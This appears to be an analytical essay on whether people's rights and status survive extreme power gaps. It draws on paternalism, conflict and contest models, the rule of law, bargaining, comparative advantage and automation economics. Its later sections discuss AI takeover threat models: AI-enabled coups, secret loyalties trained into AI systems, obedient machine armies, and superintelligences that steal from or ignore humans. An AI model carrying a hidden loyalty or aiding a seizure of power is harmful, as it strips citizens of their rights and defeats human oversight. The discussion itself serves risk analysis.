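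Gentzel's argument therefore gives good reason to think that the threshold ought to stay where it is, but it can't show that the threshold is in fact fixed. Whether normal adults could manage in an enhanced society depends on their abilities and that society's demands, and no political principle can settle that. The principle can still block the inference from "she can't manage" to "we may take over". The enhanced could then offer advice, simplify the choice, or let her make a mistake.

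How firmly it blocks that inference depends on why paternalism is wrong. *Coercive public health policies need context-specific ethical justifications* traces Mill's opposition to two worries, that states will abuse their power in the name of protecting people and that they will misjudge what is good for others. As the gap in ability grows, the second worry probably weakens, because a vastly abler agent might be better than you at predicting which job would make you happy. But the first worry gets stronger, because you would find it harder to tell whether the agent was protecting you or using you.

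Cholbi's objection to paternalism doesn't depend on who is more often right. He argues that paternalists put their own judgement in place of another person's, and so treat her as less than an equal participant in social life. He thinks people owe one another deference even when they reason imperfectly, so the objection still applies across a very wide gap in ability. But he accepts that a large enough benefit can outweigh it, powerful as it is. This is a weakness when the paternalist is far more capable, because such an agent can offer larger benefits and prevent more harm. If people weighed each case separately, the benefits would outweigh the objection more and more often as the gap grew. With a fixed threshold, nobody weighs benefits against the objection once a person is above it, so those who expect a very wide gap have reason to prefer a threshold.

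Such a threshold lasts only as long as the people above and below it choose to keep it. The kind of enhancement might matter as much as the amount. Jefferson, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Enhancement and Civic Virtue* that some biomedical enhancements could strengthen civic qualities such as solidarity and the willingness to reason with opponents rather than coerce them. They also consider the risk that unequal access would produce a politically skilled elite that served its own interests. Greater intelligence alone would make the majority better able to protect or exploit others, without giving it any particular reason to prefer protecting them.

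### Whether greater ability could bring higher status

Wikler's argument threatens people's liberties but not their moral status. A person whom a court has barred from managing her own money has the same claim as anyone else not to be killed or used. Philosophers disagree about whether everyone would still have an equal claim to these protections if some agents became far more capable than any human.

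Buchanan thinks people would still have equal moral status if some were enhanced. In *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009), he treats personhood as a threshold, with equal moral status for everyone who reaches it. Someone who became better at practical reasoning, or at holding others to account and answering to them, would be an enhanced person, not a new kind of being that ranks above persons. He points out that people already differ greatly in these capacities, and that hardly anyone is tempted to give up equal status because of it.

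*Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement* (McMahan 2009) questions whether equal rights would hold between us and "supra-persons", whose mental capacities exceed ours by more than ours exceed those of the highest animals. McMahan says most people think it could be right to kill one innocent person if that were the only way to save enough others from murder. Suppose everyone agreed that "enough" meant about 1,000. McMahan thinks it plausible that killing one ordinary person might be permissible if it saved only 950 supra-persons, or 900, while killing one supra-person might require saving 1,100 ordinary people, or even 2,000. A second threshold of moral status would then separate supra-persons from us, as the existing one separates us from animals.

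He challenges Buchanan to explain why differences in capacity should stop mattering just where human beings happen to be. If our mental capacities place us above animals, someone with far greater capacities might be above us. The belief that there is only one threshold, and that all of us are above it, seems to him "too congenial to be true".

Some people would avoid the difficulty by basing equal status on being human. According to Bostrom and Savulescu, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama holds that liberal democracy depends on an essence all humans share, an undefined "factor X" that enhancement might destroy. But McMahan notes that supra-persons could differ from us enough to count as another species. If species mattered to status, this difference might support their claim to a higher one. It would also be odd if we needed a biologist to determine their status.

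McMahan also concedes that Buchanan is probably right that merely having *more* of the capacities we already have would not create a higher status. He thinks a new capacity might, if it emerged from many improvements together, as self-consciousness presumably did during evolution. He suggests that supra-persons might have a kind of free will that many philosophers think humans lack, or that they might directly experience other people's mental states while reflecting on them from their own point of view.

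Neither of these is very convincing. A stronger form of free will would make someone more responsible for what she does, but it's unclear why it would make killing her worse. Direct access to other minds might make her a better moral agent, but some people are already much better moral agents than others, and a kind person has no stronger right to life than a callous one. McMahan himself says that his speculations prove nothing, and his numbers are hard to interpret because he gives supra-persons longer lives and a greater capacity for well-being. Someone who accepts the figure of 950 may be responding to how much each victim would lose rather than to rank.

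Buchanan has the stronger argument about enhanced versions of familiar abilities, a category that includes most of the strong agents anyone can describe in detail. Douglas (2013), however, argues that Buchanan's defence fails and that enhancements might make ordinary people less immune to permissible harm. Douglas adds that this need not make the overall distribution of immunity worse, though that would do little for the people who had less of it.

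How much a higher status would change depends on the size of the gap. If the figure is 950 instead of 1,000, the difference is 5 per cent and would matter only in emergencies so extreme that they almost never reach the courts. But nothing in McMahan's argument fixes the figure. He observes that most people would accept killing a chimpanzee if its organs could save one human being, and if the gap between supra-persons and ordinary people were as large, ordinary people would be in terrible danger. Even then, supra-persons would not have acquired a right to govern, because being harder to justify sacrificing does not give someone authority over others. A supra-person could still be bound by a contract with somebody of ordinary ability.

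In *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?*, Agar argues that beings who fall short of a moral status can't adequately describe what it takes to have it. He infers that there are probably statuses above personhood that humans could never describe, and concludes that we should avoid actions that risk creating anyone who has one. If he is right, ordinary people could never check a claim to higher status for themselves and would have to take the word of the agents who stood to gain from it.

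## How law binds the strongest agent

Equal status does not by itself protect anyone from robbery, even if everybody accepts it. For protection, people rely on a third-party enforcer, such as the state, that is stronger than both sides to a dispute and can make either keep the rules. But the strongest agent in a society has no such enforcer above it. Dragu and Polborn (2013) point out in *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law* that Jean Bodin, Hobbes and the jurist John Austin all thought it incoherent to say that law limits a government, because the government would have to bind itself.

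Yet governments do lose cases in their own courts and pay the judgments. One reason is that the strongest agent may still be weaker than many others combined. Another is that rulers need other people to carry out their orders.

### How many people have to resist

Economists who study conflict use a contest formula to turn two sides' strengths into a chance of winning. In its simplest form,

chance of winning = own strength ÷ total strength of both sides.

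As an illustration, suppose that an agent of strength S faces 1,000 people, each of strength 1, and that the strengths of those who resist add up.

| S | Agent's chance of winning if all 1,000 resist | Agent's chance of winning if 50 (5%) resist |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1% | 17% |
| 100 | 9% | 67% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 91% | 99.5% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 99.95% |

At S = 100 the result depends mostly on whether people act together. At S = 100,000 it hardly matters what they do.

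Whether the agent attacks also depends on the stakes. If n people resist, its odds of winning are S to n, so attacking is worthwhile only if S times what it would gain by winning is greater than n times what it would lose by failing. At S = 100, with everyone resisting, the gain has to be more than ten times the loss. With 50 people resisting, a gain of just over half the loss is enough. At S = 100,000, even unanimous resistance deters the agent only if it would lose more than 100 times as much by failing as it would gain by winning. Deterrence therefore weakens gradually as the gap grows, and it weakens faster for an agent with little to lose, such as a software agent with a backup, than for a king who expects to be executed if he fails.

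The simple formula leaves out how strongly superior force translates into success. Hirshleifer (2000), in *The Macrotechnology of Conflict*, measures this with a decisiveness parameter and applies it to battles, strikes, lawsuits and redistributive politics. The usual version raises each side's strength to a power, m, before comparing them. At m = 2, the agent with S = 100 has a 1% chance of winning against everyone and an 80% chance against 50 people. High decisiveness therefore helps the population when it is united but hurts it when it is divided.

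Staying united is difficult because each person contributes so little. When 999 others are already resisting an agent of strength 100, the last person to join lowers the agent's chance of winning by less than 0.01 percentage points, and might be shot for joining. Organised groups have more reason to act. If these 1,000 people belong to two blocs of 500 and one bloc is already resisting, the other can cut the agent's chance from 17% to 9% by joining.

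### Agreeing on what counts as a violation

*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) treats the policing of rights as a coordination problem among citizens. In the basic version of the model, a ruler faces two groups. Either group can challenge him at some loss to itself, but a challenge succeeds only if both groups join it. If he robs both, both have a reason to challenge him, so he does better to rob one and either leave the other alone or give it a share of the proceeds.

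Suppose, for illustration, that a challenge costs each group 1 and that being robbed costs a group 3 in every round. If the ruler robs group B, group A gains nothing immediately by helping. It has a reason to help only if B would otherwise leave A undefended later. With δ again as the discount factor, helping pays if

1 ≤ 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3δ/(1 − δ),

which is true whenever δ is at least 1/4. So even a fairly impatient group should help, provided that it expects to be next. If the ruler instead pays A something in every round out of what he takes from B, and A trusts him to go on paying, A does better to stay out of it.

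Several arrangements can therefore last, including one in which the ruler respects everybody's rights and one in which he and a favoured group live off the rest. Citizens also differ in what they want and what they think their rights are, so they find it hard to agree on when to act. A constitution or a pact between elites can help by stating in advance which acts count as violations. Weingast calls a limit self-enforcing when it is in officials' interest to respect it.

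He applies the model to England's Glorious Revolution of 1688. Charles II had attacked the Whig party's political base, and the rival Tories went along with it. His brother James II then turned on the Tories too, and leading men of both parties combined against him. The Declaration of Rights that followed listed things a king must not do, so that both parties would recognise the next violation. The case fits the model well, although a Dutch army also helped the coalition.

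In *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, Hadfield and Weingast (2014) extend the idea to law in general. They complain that most theories assume either a government already strong enough to impose penalties or citizens who already like to follow rules, and that neither assumption explains how legal order begins. In their model, ordinary people punish offenders by refusing to deal with them or damaging their reputations. To coordinate, they need a shared standard of what deserves punishment and an institution that can say how the standard applies. The model predicts that this works only if the institution has qualities such as stability, openness, universality and clarity. Hadfield and Weingast admit that they don't yet know how to build legal order where none exists.

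Universality matters partly because people seldom take risks for a system that gives them nothing. *The logic of commitment* argues that the rule of law depends on citizens' commitment to it and should last longer where the law treats them more equally. The paper checks this reasoning with a computer simulation of repeated interactions.

In all these accounts, people must recognise a violation and know that others recognise it too. A strong agent can therefore break up a coalition without fighting it, by making its conduct hard to interpret. If an agent of strength 100 leaves 95% of people unsure whether it has done anything wrong, and they don't join the fight, its chance of winning rises from 9% to 67%.

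### The people who carry out orders

In an essay on government published in 1741, Hume wrote that an Egyptian sultan or a Roman emperor might drive his subjects like animals, but had to lead his own guards by their opinion. Most of a ruler's strength comes from other people. Suppose 100 soldiers fight for a ruler against 50 civilians, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the fighters. If 60 of the soldiers change sides, the ruler's chance of winning falls from 67% to 27%.

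Dragu and Polborn model this dependence. The ruler chooses a legal or an illegal policy, and each official then decides how much effort to put into carrying it out. An official who helps with an illegal policy risks punishment once the ruler is gone. The expected punishment is the chance that the ruler falls, times the chance that somebody then holds the official to account, times a penalty that rises with the official's effort. This risk is real, though often distant. Greece prosecuted members of the army and police within two years of its return to democracy in 1974, while courts in Chile and Argentina began convicting hundreds of officials more than 20 years after military rule ended.

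The ruler is less likely to fall if most officials work hard for him, so each official's best choice depends on what the others do. Suppose obeying is worth 2 to an official, but half of those who obeyed will face a penalty of 10 if the ruler falls. If the other officials obey, the ruler has a 10% chance of falling and the expected penalty is only 0.5, so the official is better off obeying. If the others make little effort, the ruler has a 60% chance of falling, and the expected penalty rises to 3, which is more than obeying is worth.

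Widely known human rights laws can lead officials to drag their feet on an illegal order instead of obeying it, because each expects the others to see the order as illegal too. The ruler may then prefer a legal policy that officials carry out properly to an illegal one that they carry out badly. This works only if officials think they might later be punished for obeying. In the example, if the penalty were zero, every official would obey regardless of what the others did.

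Some rulers have reason to surround themselves with people who could bring them down. In *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, Myerson (2008) models a leader who must promise captains an income to get them to fight for him, but is tempted not to pay once he has won. If he deals with each captain separately, a cheated captain can withdraw only his own support, so the leader can make credible promises to only a limited number of them. If he gathers them in a court, they all learn when he cheats one of them and can desert him together. That threat makes his promises credible and lets him recruit a larger force. Myerson calls the standards that supporters enforce this way a leader's "personal constitution", and he thinks that formal constitutions rest on it.

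This agreement protects the captains but not the general population. A king who always pays his barons can treat the peasants as he likes, unless the barons need the peasants or the peasants can act for themselves.

### When weaker sides gain ground

So far we have assumed that each side's strength is fixed, but people also choose how hard to fight. In *The Paradox of Power*, Hirshleifer (1991) observes that poorer or smaller sides often improve their position relative to richer ones. He argues that this happens because poorer sides have good reason to put a larger share of their resources into the struggle.

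In a simplified version of his argument, a rich side has 99 units of resources and a poor side has 1. Each side divides its units between fighting and producing. Everything they produce goes into a common pool, and the contest formula sets each side's share based on how much each spends on fighting. The poor side would keep little of anything it produced, so it spends its whole unit on fighting. The rich side gets most of the pool and loses by shrinking it, so it does best to spend only 9 units on fighting. That leaves a pool of 90, of which the rich side gets 81 and the poor side gets 9. The poor side started with 1% of the resources and ends with 10% of the income.

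The result changes with the decisiveness parameter, m:

| m | Rich side's spending on fighting | Poor side's share of the pool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9 | 10% |
| 2 | 5.7 | 3% |
| 4 | 3.3 | 0.9% |

At m = 4 the paradox fails, because the poor side ends with a smaller share than it started with. This matches Hirshleifer's conclusion that the richer side increases its share only when conflict is decisive enough. He uses the paradox to explain why politics often redistributes income from rich to poor. The threat of revolt has also helped poor people win the vote.

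An extreme gap could undermine the paradox in other ways too. The rich side in the example holds back because fighting uses up resources that it could put into production. An agent that needed almost no resources to fight would have no reason to hold back. The poor side also has to survive long enough to claim its share, which may be very small even if it is larger than the share it started with. At m = 1, a side that begins with one ten-thousandth of the resources ends with 1% of the income.

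*Economics of Conflict*, a handbook overview of this research, notes that a party's share can fall as its productivity rises, and that longer time horizons can lead to open conflict instead of a settlement. One reason for such conflict is that a victory now may weaken an opponent permanently, which is worth more to someone who cares about the distant future. Patience always favoured peace in the repeated game between a strong and a weak party, but neither party in that game could win permanently.

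### When the terms follow the balance of force

The economist James Buchanan based a theory of law on similar reasoning in *The Limits of Liberty* (1975). He begins with anarchy, in which people divide their effort among producing, stealing and guarding goods until nobody can gain by changing the mix. He calls the outcome the natural distribution. Everyone can then gain by agreeing to stop stealing and guarding, and this agreement creates property rights. But nobody will accept an agreement that leaves them with less than they would have without it.

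In the example where one side has 99 units and the other has 1, fighting at m = 1 uses up 10 units and leaves the rich side with 81 and the poor side with 9. Both would gain from any peaceful division of the full 100 that gave the rich side more than 81 and the poor side more than 9. If they shared the saving equally, they would have 86 and 14. At m = 4, where weapons are more decisive, fighting would leave them with about 95 and less than 1, and sharing the saving equally would give them about 97 and 3. The starting resources are the same in both cases and both sides agree voluntarily, but more decisive weapons reduce the poor side's share from 14 units to about 3.

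Buchanan accepted that if people differed enough in strength, they might agree to something like a slave contract, in which the weak work for the strong and keep slightly more than bare subsistence. He also expected people to press for new terms when the balance of force shifted from the one that had produced existing rights. On his theory, then, a quickly widening gap in strength can endanger people's rights before it becomes very large, because the stronger side can already expect better terms.

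*Equilibrium in the Jungle* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2007) describes an imaginary economy without resistance. Everybody knows who is stronger than whom, and a stronger agent can take anything from a weaker one without losing anything himself. The economy is in equilibrium when nobody wants anything that he could take. In the main version, the strongest agent chooses whatever he likes best, the next strongest chooses from what remains, and so on down to the weakest. With three people and three houses, the weakest person gets the house that neither of the others chose.

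Under standard assumptions, this outcome is efficient in the economist's sense, meaning that nobody could be better off without somebody else being worse off. Textbooks present the same property as an important merit of competitive markets. In another of the paper's examples, merchants buy houses with unequal amounts of gold, and the richest merchant gets the house that the strongest would have seized. In his closing comments, Rubinstein stresses that he isn't recommending the jungle. He argues that how we judge either system depends on what people bring to it, so we may not favour the market's results if people got their wealth unfairly.

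In the jungle, the strongest agent would get everything if there were no limit to how much he could consume. Piccione and Rubinstein defend this limit for basic needs but concede that the desire for wealth has no such bound, partly because wealth brings status and influence. The main model also rules out coalitions, so two weaker people can't join forces to keep a house, as Weingast's citizens could. Piccione adds that production in the jungle might be wasteful, because the strongest agent could choose methods that suited him without considering what they left for others.

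### Superintelligence that obeys its owner

*By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* (2026) argues that artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than any human, would give one person this sort of freedom from resistance. The essay's premise is that liberal democracy depends on a balance of power in which no individual can do too much damage. In its scenario, DARPA, the American military's research agency, builds the first superintelligence, and the head of the programme decides to seize power. The president could order the army to capture the data centres, but the AI would defeat the army. Congress could demand control of the system, but DARPA could refuse.

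The argument assumes that the AI does what its owner wants, so making AI obedient doesn't answer it. It also applies whether a democracy or a dictatorship builds the system first, and in either case liberal democracy would survive only "by the grace of whoever controls ASI".

In the contest formula, this assumes that S is so large that even unanimous resistance makes no difference. The conclusion follows fairly easily from that assumption, so the dispute is about whether one person would ever command so much strength. The essay describes two ways this could be avoided. Progress might be slow and control of AI widely shared, with each new generation too weak to overpower all the copies of the one before. Or the AI might refuse to violate people's rights. The essay argues that neither should be expected by default, partly because the most advanced models need supercomputers and their developers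 have strong reasons not to share them.

One reader of the essay objects that dozens of serious developers in rival countries are racing at once, which looks more like the start of a messy contest than of a monopoly. The reader adds that the United States had overwhelming military superiority in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but couldn't turn it into stable government. The reader also argues that people also predicted that the extreme gap in capability created by nuclear weapons would inevitably produce authoritarian rule, yet what followed was dangerous but not totalitarian.

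The nuclear comparison does count against the words "strong default". The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 until the Soviet test of 1949, and neither its president, its generals nor the scientists who built the bomb used it to take over the country. But a bomb can't patrol a city, collect taxes or find out who is plotting, so American leaders still needed millions of soldiers, officials and workers. In the occupations, the United States similarly needed local people to staff the police and the ministries. These cases are good evidence that the power to destroy does not bring the power to govern, but we can learn much less from them about a technology that could also staff the police and the ministries.

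The same reader doubts that everyone in the controlling organisation would go along with a coup, because people have their own interests and have often resisted illegitimate power grabs through whistleblowing, sabotage and defection. This is the best reason to think the head of a research programme couldn't seize power today. According to another comment in the discussion, a data centre full of AI systems as clever as human geniuses would still rely on its host country for energy and staff. Both objections weaken as machines take over more of the work.

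Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine that change in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They argue that even dictators have needed other people to fight, administer and produce, and that this need spreads power through society. AI systems able to replace soldiers and officials would remove it. They identify three main risks:

- Leaders could openly build a workforce of AI systems that are loyal to them personally.
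- Somebody involved in training could give AI systems a secret loyalty, which would remain hidden when governments and armies came to rely on them.
- A small group could have exclusive access to systems that are exceptionally good at weapons design, strategy or hacking.

A leader would not have to replace a whole army. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out that a few battalions have been enough for a coup when they could keep other forces from intervening.

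Obedient machines would remove both holds that officials and supporters have over a ruler. In Dragu and Polborn's model, a machine that fears no trial and has no career to lose puts full effort into an illegal order, so a human rights law has nothing to coordinate. In Myerson's model, a leader whose supporters want no reward does not need a court to make his promises credible. The size of the power gap can therefore be a poor guide to the danger. Against 50 resisters, a ruler with 100 machine soldiers wins 67% of the time, while a ruler with 200 human soldiers wins only 32% of the time if 60% of them join the resisters.

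A ruler who replaced his human guards with AI systems would depend on those systems instead, and would be safe only if they obeyed him. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers and governments to make use of this dependence by ensuring that AI systems in government and the armed forces follow the law and refuse to help with coups. They also recommend that independent experts test the systems for secret loyalties, and that several bodies have access to the most powerful capabilities so that they can check one another. An AI system that refused an illegal order would then check the ruler as a reluctant official does now. However, human officials decide separately, so some may refuse even if most obey. Thousands of copies of one AI system would probably all refuse or all obey, so a single hidden flaw in its training could make every copy obey.

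## Exchange between very unequal parties

A ruler whose machines fight for him might still want to trade with the people he could defeat. People don't normally accept a deal that leaves them worse off than refusing it would, so trade seems to protect the weak even without courts or coalitions. But if refusing means starving, they would accept an offer only slightly better than starvation.

### Splitting 100 units

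The mathematician John Nash gave the standard analysis of bargaining in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). Two parties can share a gain if they agree on how to divide it. If they don't agree, each gets its disagreement point, which is what it would have without a deal. Nash set four conditions for a solution. It should leave none of the gain unclaimed, treat parties in identical positions identically, not depend on the units used to measure benefit, and not change if an option the parties would not have chosen is removed. The only rule that meets all four is to choose the division that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains over their disagreement points.

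Suppose a strong side and a weak side have 100 units to divide, and each values every unit equally. If the strong side gets x, and the disagreement points are s for the strong side and w for the weak one, they maximise

(x − s)(100 − x − w),

which gives

x = s + (100 − s − w)/2.

Each side gets its disagreement point plus half of what the agreement adds.

| Strong side without a deal | Weak side without a deal | What agreement adds | Strong side gets | Weak side gets |
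| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 60 | 0 | 40 | 80 | 20 |
| 60 | −20 | 60 | 90 | 10 |
| 90 | 0 | 10 | 95 | 5 |
| More than 100 | 0 | Nothing | No deal | No deal |

A strong side might have a disagreement point of 60 because it has other partners to deal with. If it can also threaten to do 20 units of damage to the weak side for refusing, the weak side's share falls from 20 to 10, even though carrying out the threat would earn the strong side nothing. A disagreement point of 90 could mean that the strong side can seize that much after subtracting its losses from the fight. The weak side then gets 5, half of what a fight would waste.

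If the strong side can net more than 100 units by seizure, no division of the 100 units can give it as much as it could take. This can happen if the 100 units are what the two sides would produce together and the strong side has a more valuable use for the weak side's land.

Need also weakens a party's bargaining position. A hungry person usually values the first few units much more than the last few. If the weak side's benefit is the square root of the units it gets, Nash's rule gives it only 33 of the 100, even when both disagreement points are zero.

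### Why a better producer still gains from trade

The economist David Ricardo showed in 1817 that even an agent that is better at everything can gain by trading. The reason is comparative advantage, which means being able to produce something while giving up less of other goods than a trading partner would.

Suppose that in an hour a strong agent can make 1,000 tools or 100 meals, and a weak agent can make 1 tool or 1 meal. The strong agent gives up 10 tools for each meal it cooks, while the weak agent gives up only 1. If they trade at 5 tools a meal, the weak agent spends its hour cooking and ends up with 5 tools instead of 1. The strong agent gets a meal for 5 tools instead of 10, so it is 5 tools better off.

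The strong agent can make 5 tools in 18 seconds. If explaining the order, checking the meal and collecting it take more than 18 seconds for each hour the weak agent works, the strong agent is better off cooking for itself. The next table shows how this 18-second limit changes as the strong agent improves.

| Strong agent's output in an hour | What a meal costs it to make | What it gains by paying 5 tools | Time it can spare for the deal |
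| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 tools or 100 meals | 10 tools | 5 tools | 18 seconds |
| 10,000 tools or 1,000 meals | 10 tools | 5 tools | 1.8 seconds |
| 10,000 tools or 100 meals | 100 tools | 95 tools | 34 seconds |
| 1,000 tools or 1,000 meals | 1 tool | Nothing | None |

A wider gap can therefore help or hurt the weak agent. If the strong agent improves only at making tools, the weak agent can get up to 100 tools for a meal. If the strong agent improves only at cooking, the trade ends. If the strong agent improves equally at both, the possible exchange rates stay the same, but smaller and smaller inconveniences can stop the trade.

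In *Liberalism Forever* (2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib use this reasoning to defend markets for the far future. The philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse worry that parties that wanted as many resources as possible, valued each unit equally and didn't mind waiting might have nothing to trade, because any gain for one would be a loss for another. Goldstein and Salib reply that specialisation and innovation increase the total. For example, one civilisation might study propulsion while another studies computing, and comparative advantage would let them trade even if their technology differed enormously.

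Ricardo's result compares trading with working alone. It does not show that the gains from trade cover the costs of trading, that the stronger party would rather trade than take what the weaker party has, or that the weaker party earns enough to live on.

### The cost of dealing with the weak

People who doubt that a superintelligence would trade with humans often point out that we don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023), in *We Don't Trade With Ants*, argues that ants could do useful work for us, but we can't communicate with them well enough to trade. Ants could clean pipes, chase away other insects and mend cracks that people can't reach. By her rough estimate, a colony of a million ants eats about $3 worth of food a day and could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5, while light cleaning by people costs around $35 an hour. But we can't tell ants what we want or make them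 understand that we would pay. An AI system could talk to us, so she thinks this obstacle would not apply.

Grace is right that ants are a poor example of uselessness, and that a trade needs only a few shared ideas. But communication can be possible and still take too long. The two agents in the second row of the table might understand each other perfectly and still fail to trade, because explaining the order takes two seconds. Goldstein and Salib concede that if the gap in intelligence became too vast, communicating with humans might take too much time or effort to make hiring them worthwhile. They add that somebody would then have a reason to enhance human abilities, although only while doing so cost less than building another machine.

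Passing work back and forth takes time even when nobody misunderstands anything. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) models a job as a series of steps and proves that a person may lose a step to an AI system even when she has the comparative advantage at it, however large that advantage is. Suppose she can do the middle step of three in 5 minutes, while checking an AI system's attempt at that step alone would take her 8. If the system does all three steps and she checks only the final result, including the middle step might add just 2 minutes of checking. Giving the system the whole job then takes the least time, because she can check the middle step together with the steps on either side.

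### Trading or taking

Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage assumes that each side can refuse to trade and walk away. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, illustrates the theory in his essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* with two countries that make hot dogs and buns. Trade saves the more productive country 1 hour of work in 26, and the less productive one 5 in 50. Yudkowsky argues that the potential gains from trade did not stop Europeans from taking land in the Americas. He writes of the people who lived there, "Their labor wasn't necessarily more profitable than the land they lived on."

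Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to sunlight. A superintelligence that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would give up less than a billionth of its income by leaving a gap for the Earth. For someone with $170 billion, the same fraction would be about $77, and he points out that rich people do not hand over $77 just because they would hardly miss it. Humans could earn the sunlight through trade only if they used it to make something the superintelligence valued more than what it could make with the same light.

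Grace objects to the idea that the strong can steal instead of trading. Trade often creates something that did not exist before and so could not have been stolen, such as a clean pipe. People could take little from ants by force except their dirt and a few crumbs. But this is partly because we can't communicate with ants, which also stops us from hiring them. Someone who can give orders can also make threats, as plantation owners did. An AI system able to communicate with humans could either trade with them or threaten them. Grace's own example of a minimal trade, telling ants "go over there and we won't kill you", benefits the ants only because we could kill them.

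Weak parties can sometimes protect themselves by having less to steal. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models an encounter in which humans can produce zinc for trade or produce only for their own subsistence, and a superintelligence can steal, trade or ignore them. In the hardest case, the superintelligence has one chance to steal, so it doesn't risk losing future trade by doing so. If the humans have produced for trade, its best option is to steal, so they produce only for subsistence. That leaves so little to take that stealing isn't worth the energy and attention, and the superintelligence has to pay in advance if it wants more.

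It will pay only if

β ≥ I/E,

where E is what it gets from trade, I is what it gets from ignoring the humans, and β is its discount factor, like δ in the repeated game. If trade is worth 10 and ignoring them is worth 8, β has to be at least 0.8. An agent that was already earning 1,000 and could add only 2 by trading would need a β of at least 0.998. So the more it can do alone, the more patience trade requires, and an impatient agent ignores the humans instead.

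That would be a good outcome for people who could live well by themselves. The strategy works because the humans can choose not to produce the zinc. It offers little protection against an agent that wants land or energy, because humans can't avoid occupying land or needing energy.

### Earning enough to live

Draft horses are the usual counterexample to the idea that comparative advantage guarantees a living. Marginal Revolution's *Does the theory of comparative advantage apply to horses?* (2012) describes how tractors reduced the need for them and owners sold many for meat. Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, says the horse example was among the most common replies to his claim that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the tasks people can, would not make human labour worthless. Horses presumably still had a comparative advantage in something, but their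 work no longer covered the cost of feeding them.

A party can have a comparative advantage and still earn less than it needs to stay alive. Ricardo's arithmetic, as Yudkowsky says, assumes that everyone's labour continues to exist. The case of horses is enough to refute the general claim that comparative advantage guarantees a living, even though horses, unlike people, never agreed to the arrangement, owned nothing and could not learn another trade.

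The strong agent's alternatives limit that wage. In the original example, nobody can sell it a meal for more than 10 tools, because above that price it would rather cook. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) extends this idea to an economy in which computers can do all valuable work, and wages approach the opportunity cost of the computing power needed to reproduce a person's work. If replacing an hour of someone's work takes computing power that could earn $3 elsewhere, her hourly wage tends towards $3. *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?* (Benzell and Fradkin) connects the model to the argument about ants.

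Restrepo thinks much of today's work might never be automated because it may not be important enough to justify the computing power (Fortune, 2026). Labour's share of national income still falls towards zero in his model, which could happen without any wage cuts. If total wages stayed at 60 while national income grew from 100 to 60,000, labour's share would fall from 60% to 0.1%. Workers could buy as much as before, unless the owners of computers bid up the price of things workers needed.

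Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, show how wages could fall outright. In their model, production combines many tasks of different complexity. Machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and only people can do the rest. At first, automation raises wages, because plentiful machines take over some tasks and make the remaining human work more valuable. Eventually there are too few human-only tasks to employ everyone. Some people then have to do tasks that machines can also do, and the wage falls to what an equal amount of capital earns.

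With capital K and labour L, this happens when the automated share of tasks reaches K/(K + L). That threshold is one half when capital equals labour, and 10/11, or about 91%, when there is ten times as much capital as labour. In one of Korinek and Suh's illustrations with that much capital, wages rise until machines can do about 80% of tasks and then drop by about 85%. The collapse requires cheap substitutes for workers that people can keep building, but no machine in the model is better than a person at any task.

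Korinek and Suh also simulate full automation over 20 years. Wages rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete, and output goes on to grow by 18% a year. Their starting values imply a wage of about 1.4 units of output, which falls to 0.5. They describe several ways for wages to recover or keep rising:

- Some tasks might always be too complex for machines. If enough of these remain and capital grows fast enough, wages can rise for ever.
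- Society might reserve some jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges.
- Automated research might raise the productivity of everything, including human work.
- A government might slow automation down, though the economy would eventually give up almost all the output it could have had.

Their results get worse when production also needs a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals. If automation continues towards completion, wages then always fall to the return on capital, however many complex tasks are left at any given time. With the same values for saving and depreciation, that return would be 0.14 instead of 0.5. The model has no subsistence level, so we can't infer from these numbers whether anyone would starve. It also treats the population as one household that owns all the capital and gets richer as its wages collapse, whereas a family that owned nothing would lose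 its wages without gaining anything from capital.

*Organizing Intelligence* (2026) reports a less drastic outcome in a simulation of firms after the arrival of AI that anyone can copy. All fourteen simulated humans keep their jobs, but specialists' wages fall by 30% and coordinators' by 46%. In this kind of model, humans stay employed as long as their pay reflects their productivity relative to AI and is at least what they could get outside the firm.

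A more hopeful essay on the economics website Econlib argues that computing power is scarce, so machines have to specialise and leave people the work that depends on judgement and physical presence. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, doubts that people's abilities would stay constant. If machines always outcompete people, people may stop investing in skills and have fewer successful people to learn from. Carvalho sees an unlikely but catastrophic "tail risk" that replacing people could then take less energy than keeping them, even in work where they had a comparative advantage.

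Goldstein and Salib think wages might well move in the opposite direction. They argue that human wages tend to rise as AI becomes more capable, because each hour AI spends on work humans could do then takes it away from more valuable work. The third row of the table shows this case, where a meal is worth up to 100 tools. But they concede two exceptions besides the burden of communication. If AI runs out of valuable work, its time becomes less valuable and human wages fall. The effect also reverses if AI is short of something people need to live.

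Suppose the weak agent in the example rents a small plot of land to live on, and the strong agent could use the same plot to make 20 more tools an hour. A landlord would then want at least 20 tools an hour in rent, but the weak agent can earn at most 10. It can't afford to live there, although trading with the strong agent still makes it better off than working alone. If the weak agent owned the plot, it could stay, or rent it out for 20 tools an hour and live somewhere cheaper. Owning land would therefore protect it, provided that somebody enforced its title.

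This last exception may be the normal case, since data centres and people both use energy and land. Goldstein and Salib would answer that voters can tax the gains from AI and share them out. That may be true, but then the protection comes from government rather than exchange.

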